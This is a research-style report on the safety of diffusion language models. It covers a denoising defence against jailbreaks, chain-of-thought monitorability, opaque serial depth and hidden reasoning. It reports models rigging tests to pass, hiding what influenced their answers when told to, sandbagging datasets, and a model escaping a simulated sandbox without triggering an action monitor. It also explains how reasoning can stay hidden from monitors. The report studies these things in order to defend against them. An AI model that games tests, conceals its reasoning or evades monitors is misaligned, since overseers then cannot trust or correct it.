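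The Safety-Aware Denoiser (SAD), from Yusuf and colleagues, changes the model's predictions before the decoder commits them, so it has less to repair. It is the text version of the safe denoiser, with passages instead of pictures as the unsafe examples. In text, the clean estimate is a list of probabilities for each blank. Let p be the model's probability for a token at some position, and u the probability of that token there according to the unsafe examples. The modified prediction is

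log p(new) = log p + b · (log p − log u) + a constant

where b is the strength and the constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose two tokens compete for a blank. The model gives them 0.6 and 0.4, and the unsafe examples give them 0.9 and 0.1. With b at 0.5, the new probabilities are 0.38 and 0.62, so the second token becomes the likelier one.

To calculate u, the software takes a weighted average of up to 1,000 unsafe passages, position by position. Under the exact formula, a passage would get no weight once it disagreed with a single committed token. The model's text differs from every passage within a few steps, so all the weights would then be zero. Yusuf and colleagues therefore reduce a passage's weight for each mismatch rather than setting it to zero, and average the score over the passage's length.

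This approximation is very loose. With 128-token passages and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, one more matching token raises a passage's weight by only about 9 percent, so the weighted average stays fairly close to the unweighted average of all the passages. It reflects which words are common at each position in unsafe text, but not which words occur together.

The strength b is a chosen constant, η, multiplied by how well the passages fit the current state on average. At the first step the answer is blank, so every passage fits perfectly and b equals η whatever the user has asked, whereas an exact method would start from the odds that the request leads to an unsafe answer. b falls as the model commits tokens that don't match the passages. The software also switches the correction off after a fixed window, which in the attack tests covered about the first 30 percent of 64 steps. Longer windows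 reduced quality without making the text safer, and windows that began after the first quarter of denoising had little effect.

#### Alone and with DiffuGuard

The following attack success rates are for requests from WildJailbreak, as judged by the HarmBench classifier. PAD is another attack designed for diffusion models.

| Model and attack | No defence | SAD | DiffuGuard | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
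| LLaDA, PAD | 45.6% | 29.6% | 46.4% | 30.2% |
| LLaDA, DIJA | 59.5% | 57.4% | 51.7% | 50.9% |
| LLaDA-1.5, PAD | 43.6% | 29.0% | 45.2% | 28.6% |
| LLaDA-1.5, DIJA | 64.3% | 62.8% | 53.5% | 53.5% |
| Dream, PAD | 15.4% | 14.8% | 17.4% | 15.0% |
| Dream, DIJA | 61.7% | 54.8% | 6.4% | 3.1% |

Adding SAD to DiffuGuard cut PAD's success rate by about 16 percentage points on both LLaDA models, a result Yusuf and colleagues emphasise, but SAD alone did just as well. Against DIJA, DiffuGuard provided most of the protection. In most comparisons, the combination is about as good as the better of the two defences, which is still useful for a service that can't predict which attack it will face. The researchers chose the best settings for each defence after seeing the results, so all the figures are somewhat optimistic.

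SAD also helped when there was no attack. When LLaDA's base version continued toxic passages from the web, SAD lowered the share of unsafe continuations from 19.8 to 14.8 percent. The researchers also compared SAD with resampling on 100 such passages, using MDLM, another masked model. Resampling, which generated eight continuations and chose a safe one if possible, lowered the unsafe share from 42 to 38 percent and took two hours. SAD lowered it to 33 percent in 18 minutes, three minutes more than ordinary generation.

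Most surprisingly, SAD made the models refuse less often. On WildJailbreak requests without a further attack, LLaDA's refusal rate fell from 87.4 to 6.6 percent, LLaDA-1.5's from 83.0 to 6.0 and Dream's from 83.2 to 40.7. The HarmBench classifier flagged no more answers as harmful than before, so the models may have replaced refusals with harmless discussion. They may also have refused in words that the test missed, since it recognises refusals by stock phrases. Those phrases contain common words such as "I", which also occur in unsafe passages, and SAD steers generation away from such words most strongly at the first step.

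The results from Llama Guard 3 were less reassuring. It flagged 4.6 percent of LLaDA's answers to HarmBench requests as unsafe with DiffuGuard alone, and 11.8 percent when SAD was added. Yusuf and colleagues think the change in style caused the increase, but they say they can't rule out a real loss of safety without human evaluation.

In one example, the researchers used a DIJA prompt to ask Dream for a campaign against hiring disabled people. With DiffuGuard, Dream produced a string of broken words. With SAD, it wrote a fluent plan that began by addressing stereotypes about disabled people but kept the goal of favouring other candidates. Llama Guard labelled both answers safe, but the researchers consider the label on the SAD answer partly wrong.

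## Reading the reasoning of a model that does not write in order

The monitors covered so far look for harmful content. Others try to find out how a model reached an answer or why it took an action. Reasoning models make this easier because they first write out their working in a passage called the chain of thought. In chain-of-thought monitoring, a second language model reads that passage for signs of misbehaviour. For example, a model asked to repair a program might instead rig the tests so that the broken program passes. The result may look fine, but the chain of thought may well describe the trick. Engels and colleagues point out that such cheating often shows up only there.

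The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) uses "monitorability" to mean how well people can tell, from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. The chain of thought is especially useful evidence if it records the reasoning in the order it happened. But a diffusion language model can write the last sentence first, and it may replace a word after using it in a calculation.

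### Why hard reasoning ends up in writing

A language model has a fixed number of layers. In one run, information moves up through the layers and across from earlier tokens to later ones, but never back down. Only the token chosen at the top returns to the bottom, as input to the next run. A calculation with more consecutive steps than the layers can perform therefore has to pass through written tokens. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) write in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that "thinking out loud is necessary for hard tasks". They also warn that the opportunity this gives to monitor a model's reasoning may be fragile, and ask developers to consider how their design decisions affect it.

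The words also have to mean what they appear to mean. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, argue that they usually do, because models learn to predict human writing and so use words much as people do. The argument weakens as developers add more training that rewards reasoning only for producing correct answers.

Neither argument guarantees that the written reasoning is complete or honest. In experiments by Chan and colleagues, for example, monitors that read the reasoning were worse than a probe at predicting whether the answer would be unsafe.

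### Measuring how much a model can leave unwritten

Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind turned the argument about layers into a measurement. They break the whole computation into simple operations, each with at most two inputs, and mark the points where a person could read the state. Opaque serial depth is the number of operations on the longest path between readable points.

Operations that can happen side by side count only once. Adding eight numbers takes seven additions but has a depth of 3, because four additions can happen at once, then two, then one. A tiny network with one input, two layers of four units and one output has a depth of 9:

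- The first layer needs 2 operations, a multiplication and an activation function.
- The second needs 4, because it also has to add up four numbers.
- The output needs 3, a multiplication and two rounds of addition.

For an ordinary language model, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give the approximate formula

depth ≈ L · (4 · log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

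where L is the number of layers, d is the length of the hidden state for each token and S is the number of tokens in the text, with both logarithms rounded up. A model with 40 layers, hidden states of 4,096 numbers and a text of 262,144 tokens has a depth of 40 × (48 + 18 + 17) = 3,320. Doubling the text adds only 40, while doubling the layers doubles the total.

The depth depends heavily on which states count as readable. If every token is readable, writing more tokens hardly increases the depth, because each token starts a new path. If the model instead fed its hidden state back into the first layer 1,000 times without writing anything, the depth would be 1,000 times as large. The published figures are upper bounds, since a shorter way to do the same computation may exist.

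### What DiffusionGemma passes from step to step

In June 2026, Engels and colleagues applied this measure to DiffusionGemma, which refines a canvas of 256 tokens at a time. The canvas isn't all that the model passes from one denoising step to the next. For every position, there is also a self-conditioning vector, a list of numbers computed from the model's latest predictions:

s = the sum over all tokens v of p(v) · e(v)

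Here p(v) is the probability of token v at that position, and e(v) is its embedding, the list of numbers that represents the token inside the model. If the model gives "eight" a probability of 0.6, "nine" 0.3 and "twelve" 0.1, the vector is a mix of the three embeddings in those proportions. In the next step, a small network processes the vector and adds the result to the embedding of the token on the canvas.

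The canvas can hold only one token per position, and often that token is random. The software ranks the positions by entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Starting from the lowest, it keeps predictions as long as the entropies of the kept positions, excluding the largest, add up to no more than 0.1. With entropies of 0.01, 0.03, 0.05, 0.4 and 0.9, it keeps the first four predictions, because the first three entropies add up to 0.09, and replaces the fifth with a random token. The model's guesses for the fifth position then remain only in the vectors.

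A person can read the canvas but cannot directly read the vectors. Engels and colleagues therefore calculated the depth both ways, for a context of 256,000 tokens and the maximum of 48 steps. They compared the results with the depth of Gemma 4 26B A4B, the autoregressive model whose architecture DiffusionGemma adapts.

| Model | Upper bound on opaque serial depth | Relative to Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
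| Gemma 4 26B A4B | 21,235 | 1 |
| DiffusionGemma, if the vectors are readable | 23,571 | 1.1 |
| DiffusionGemma, if they are not | 608,016 | 28.6 |

A path can run through all 48 steps unless the vectors are readable, in which case each step starts a new path. DiffusionGemma usually stops much earlier, which would cut the largest figure by about two thirds. However, the ratio of 28.6 may be too low for 48 steps, because the program that calculated these bounds counts a sorting operation that doesn't add depth, and this inflates the figure more for a long text than for a short canvas. Engels and colleagues give a theoretical formula in which the ratio is roughly the number of steps.

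### Can the vectors be read?

Engels and colleagues removed most of the information in the vectors and checked whether the model got worse. In one version, they kept only the eight most likely tokens at each position. In another, they kept only tokens with a probability of at least 3 percent. They spread the remaining probability evenly over the other tokens, so the kept tokens still had their original probabilities.

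Both versions did as well as the unmodified model on tests of programming, competition mathematics and graduate-level science. DiffusionGemma therefore seems to need little more from each vector than a short list of likely tokens, which a monitor could read.

This argument has two gaps. The exact probabilities remained in the vectors, and they could carry information that a list of tokens leaves out. The results are also averages, so some problems may depend on the part that the researchers removed. Engels and colleagues describe finding such cases as an open problem.

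A list of tokens helps a monitor only if the tokens make sense. The researchers had DiffusionGemma answer 800 real user prompts, with all 48 steps and no early stopping, and compared the retained tokens with the finished text. They sorted each token into the first of these categories that fitted:

1. It is the final token at the same position.
2. It is a final token up to ten positions away.
3. It is similar to the final token at the same position, meaning one of the 50 tokens with the closest embeddings.
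4. It is similar to a final token nearby.
5. None of these.

With the 3 percent cut-off, more than 85 percent of the retained tokens fell into the first four categories, even at the first steps. Most were early guesses at the text the model eventually wrote. When the eight most likely tokens were retained instead, many more fell into the last category, especially in later steps. Once the model is nearly certain of one token, the other seven are mostly noise, although Engels and colleagues can't rule out that these tokens carry hidden reasoning.

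The categories are broad enough that some common tokens will match by chance. For each position, they cover up to 21 final tokens and 50 similar tokens for each of those, or about 1,070 possible matches. A match also shows only that a token resembles the finished text, so the model may still have used that token for a step the text leaves out.

#### Readable by test or by design

Sheffield and colleagues, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, count DiffusionGemma as deep regardless of the test results. They want a rule that developers can apply before training a model. Under their rule, a state is readable only if the model first learned to produce it by imitating something people understand, such as text, code or pictures, and developers have not added other kinds of output or changed what the tokens stand for. DiffusionGemma's vectors don't meet this standard because they have no clear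 counterpart in anything people write. LLaDA and Dream pass only tokens and blanks from step to step, so they count as shallow.

Sheffield and colleagues think work like that of Engels and colleagues is worthwhile, but they doubt that interpreting a model's internal numbers can fully replace readable reasoning, and they expect it to work less well on larger models. They also suspect that reasoning from any text diffusion model will be less legible than ordinary chains of thought, even if it passes through tokens, because so much of the text changes at once. One alternative definition they discuss would limit how much text a model may produce in one run, allowing a sentence but not 10,000 tokens.

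The test by Engels and colleagues is better evidence about DiffusionGemma, since it measures what this model needs, but it gives much less assurance about the model's successors. DiffusionGemma's design pushes the vectors towards the embeddings of real tokens, and they warn that a different design, or a lot of training that rewards only results, could make the vectors far harder to read.

### Similar scores on half of the tests

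Even a readable state may not help a monitor answer the questions that matter. Engels and colleagues therefore also ran public tests by Guan and colleagues, in which a monitor reads a model's chain of thought and answer. The tests are of three kinds:

- The researchers add something to the prompt, such as a hint, that may change the model's answer. The monitor has to recognise its influence.
- The model solves a problem that has only a few known solutions. The monitor has to find evidence of one of them, such as the use of a particular theorem.
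- The model gets a task that it can't do honestly, such as describing a chart that is missing. The monitor has to notice if the model pretends to have done it.

DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4 had similar scores, but only six of the twelve datasets allowed a comparison. On five others, at least one of the models didn't react enough to the change in the prompt. On the missing-chart test, DiffusionGemma never misbehaved, so there was nothing to detect. The excluded datasets also include one on deliberately failing a test, so the comparison provides little evidence about deception.

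DiffusionGemma produced shorter chains of thought than Gemma 4 on every test, and the researchers had no way to set the length. Longer chains are generally easier to monitor, so the difference in length would tend to lower DiffusionGemma's scores. It doesn't explain why those scores were as good as Gemma 4's.

The most important limit is the size of the canvas. A 2,000-token chain of thought fills eight canvases, and any conclusion the model carries from one canvas to the next has to pass through finished text, as in an autoregressive model. The tests therefore covered reasoning that was sequential across canvases, and monitorability within a single canvas could be much lower. Engels and colleagues suggest testing problems that the model can solve within one canvas, in fewer than 256 tokens. Monitorability within a canvas will matter more if developers make canvases larger, because a whole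 argument could then fit inside one.

### What the final transcript can miss

Engels and colleagues also followed individual answers from step to step. They chose interesting examples and don't know how common such behaviour is.

In one example, researchers asked DiffusionGemma how many square numbers there are between 400 and 800, and told it to state its answer before its reasoning. By step 4, its top candidate for the answer was 9, which is wrong. Over the next three steps, it filled in the reasoning further down, including the square roots of the two limits, and the answer changed to 8.

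The finished text begins with 8 and then explains why. If an autoregressive model had written it, the explanation couldn't have influenced the answer. DiffusionGemma's explanation apparently corrected the answer. In other runs, the model settled on a wrong answer early and never changed it. Someone who reads only the transcript can't tell whether the reasoning led to the answer.

The same run also contained two candidate texts at once. At step 3, the model gave roughly equal probability to a one-digit answer and a two-digit answer (most often 12). The extra digit would have moved every later token one position to the right, so each of those positions had two candidate tokens, one from each version. By step 4, the two-digit version had almost disappeared, and the transcript contains no trace of it.

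Here the two versions differed mainly in spacing. Engels and colleagues found no convincing evidence that DiffusionGemma holds two texts with quite different meanings at once, though they think it might. If it does, monitoring would be harder, because a monitor would have to work out which candidates at different positions belong together.

The third example matters most for monitoring, because the transcript lacks a step that the calculation needed. The model had to continue a sequence in which each number depends on earlier ones, but write "Gold" in place of any final digit 3. In the Fibonacci sequence, for instance, "5, 8, 13, 21" would become "5, 8, 1Gold, 21", but the model would still need the 13 to calculate the 21. DiffusionGemma often solved such tasks by first writing the 3, using it to work out the later numbers, and replacing it with "Gold" once those had settled. It sometimes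 failed because "Gold" remained its second or third choice. Gemini 2.5 Pro can't do this task without a chain of thought.

### Logging the intermediate steps

A developer could recover much of this by recording, at every step and position, each token with a probability of at least 3 percent. In the first two examples, the log would show when 8 replaced 9 and how long 12 remained a candidate. In the third, it would include the missing digit. It would also show the order in which the model wrote a text. For example, when DiffusionGemma writes code, it often fills in the central logic before the variables and comments that appear above it.

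Like an ordinary chain of thought, the log would not show what happens inside a single run of the network. Safety probes on denoising steps, such as D²-Monitor, would not replace the log, because they classify requests as safe or unsafe without recovering the reasoning.

Such a log has between 3,072 and 4,096 entries for a canvas that takes the usual 12 to 16 steps, even with only one token per entry. A monitor that read everything would therefore process 12 to 16 times as much as the 256 tokens in the finished text. Engels and colleagues suggest leaving out duplicates and tokens similar to the final ones. A filter that removed every token resembling something nearby would probably delete the 3 in the number sequence, because other digits surround it. Comparing each token only with the final one at the same position should avoid this.

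It is still unclear whether the logs would improve monitoring. Engels and colleagues think the logs could even make diffusion models easier to monitor than similar autoregressive models, which leave no comparable record of rejected drafts.

### Writing order and hidden computation

Unlike Gemma 4, DiffusionGemma writes out of order and passes information between steps in a form that people can't read directly. Other designs have only one of these properties.

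| Design | Does it write its reasoning in order? | Longest computation between readable states |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reasoning model | Yes | One run of the network |
| LLaDA and Dream | No | One run |
| DiffusionGemma | Only from canvas to canvas | One step, or all the steps for a canvas if the vectors are unreadable |
| Looped model | Yes | One run, including all its loops |
| Latent chain of thought | It writes no reasoning | All the reasoning steps together |

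#### Looped models

A looped model sends each token through the same layers several times before it produces the next one. Four loops make it about four times as deep as a single pass. In October 2026, *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang) tested how well the reasoning of such models can be monitored, using Ouro, a family of small models from ByteDance that normally use four loops. In five of the eight tasks, the prompt included the correct answer as the user's guess, and a monitor checked the chain of thought for an acknowledgement that the model had relied on that guess.

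The clearest effects appeared when the researchers told the model to conceal the guess. When they increased the number of loops from four to eight, the smaller Ouro model's monitorability score fell from 77.9 to 41.8 percent on logic, from 40.8 to 23.6 percent on science and from 54.4 to 43.6 percent on engineering. On the other five tasks, the scores based on the chain of thought stayed fairly stable. Changes in the models' accuracy didn't explain the declines. But eight loops is twice the normal number, which may itself have changed how the models write.

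The researchers also compared looped models with ordinary ones of similar size or depth and found no sign that looped models are systematically harder to monitor. That comparison is less precise because the models also differ in their training.

One proposed design would remove the fixed limit on depth. It stores results from a token's later loops in the space used for its early loops, and the next token can read those results in its own early loops. *Recurrent KV-cache sharing may undermine the bounded-depth argument for CoT monitorability* (2026) explains that the hidden computation could then grow with the length of the text. The model would still have to write tokens to extend this computation, but they could be meaningless filler.

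#### Latent chains of thought

Some models feed a hidden state back in as the next input instead of writing out their reasoning. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, compared such models with ones that wrote out their reasoning and ones that answered at once. All were based on a one-billion-parameter Llama model. The researchers put the correct answer in the prompt as a hint and trained monitors to detect when the hint had changed the model's answer.

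How well a monitor worked depended less on the type of reasoning than on the task and the monitor's access to the model. A probe that read the hidden states at the answer worked well for all the models. On mathematics problems, monitors that read written reasoning could match the probe, because the working sometimes led to a different number from the one in the answer. The text was less useful on common-sense questions, because many explanations fit the same answer. When the latent reasoning was translated into text, a monitor trained on the translation matched the probe on mathematics but not on common-sense questions.

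This is encouraging for probes, but it doesn't test long hidden reasoning. On the common-sense questions, the model that answered at once was right 68.3 percent of the time, compared with 62.9 percent for the one that wrote its reasoning. Since these questions don't need a chain of thought, they can't show how much a monitor loses when a necessary chain of thought is no longer visible.

### Hidden reasoning at the frontier

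Hidden reasoning is also increasing in the most advanced models. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI had expected.

AISI tested how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing any working, measuring difficulty by the time a strong competition student would need. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 reported in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take such a student about 40 minutes, while no model tested earlier had got beyond about 6 minutes. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, a separate estimate on a wider range of tasks, puts the figure between 8 minutes and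 an hour, and probably at 15 to 40 minutes. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had predicted about 7 minutes by 2028 and 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when told to, although they have difficulty sustaining this over tens of thousands of words. Monitoring a model's actions does not fully replace monitoring its reasoning. AISI told models to break out of a simulated sandbox, a restricted environment, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45 percent of attempts by Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without triggering an alarm, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. The Mythos figure excludes the 64 percent of runs in which the model refused to try, and comes from a pre-launch version with its safeguards switched off.

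None of the causes researchers have identified involves writing out of order. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) finds that models that predict text better after their initial training also reason better without a chain of thought, and that some architectural changes also improve this ability. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase a model's control over what it writes in its chain of thought.

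Greater depth may partly explain Astra's performance, since outside researchers have speculated that it is a looped model. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, says the depth of its computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Sheffield and colleagues estimate that Astra could be two or three times as deep as OpenAI's best models just before it. That is much less than the 28.6-fold increase for DiffusionGemma if DiffusionGemma's vectors are unreadable, yet Astra can solve problems without writing that are nearly seven times as long as those earlier models could solve. Opaque serial depth limits how many consecutive hidden steps a model can take, but a better-trained model can do more with the same number of steps.
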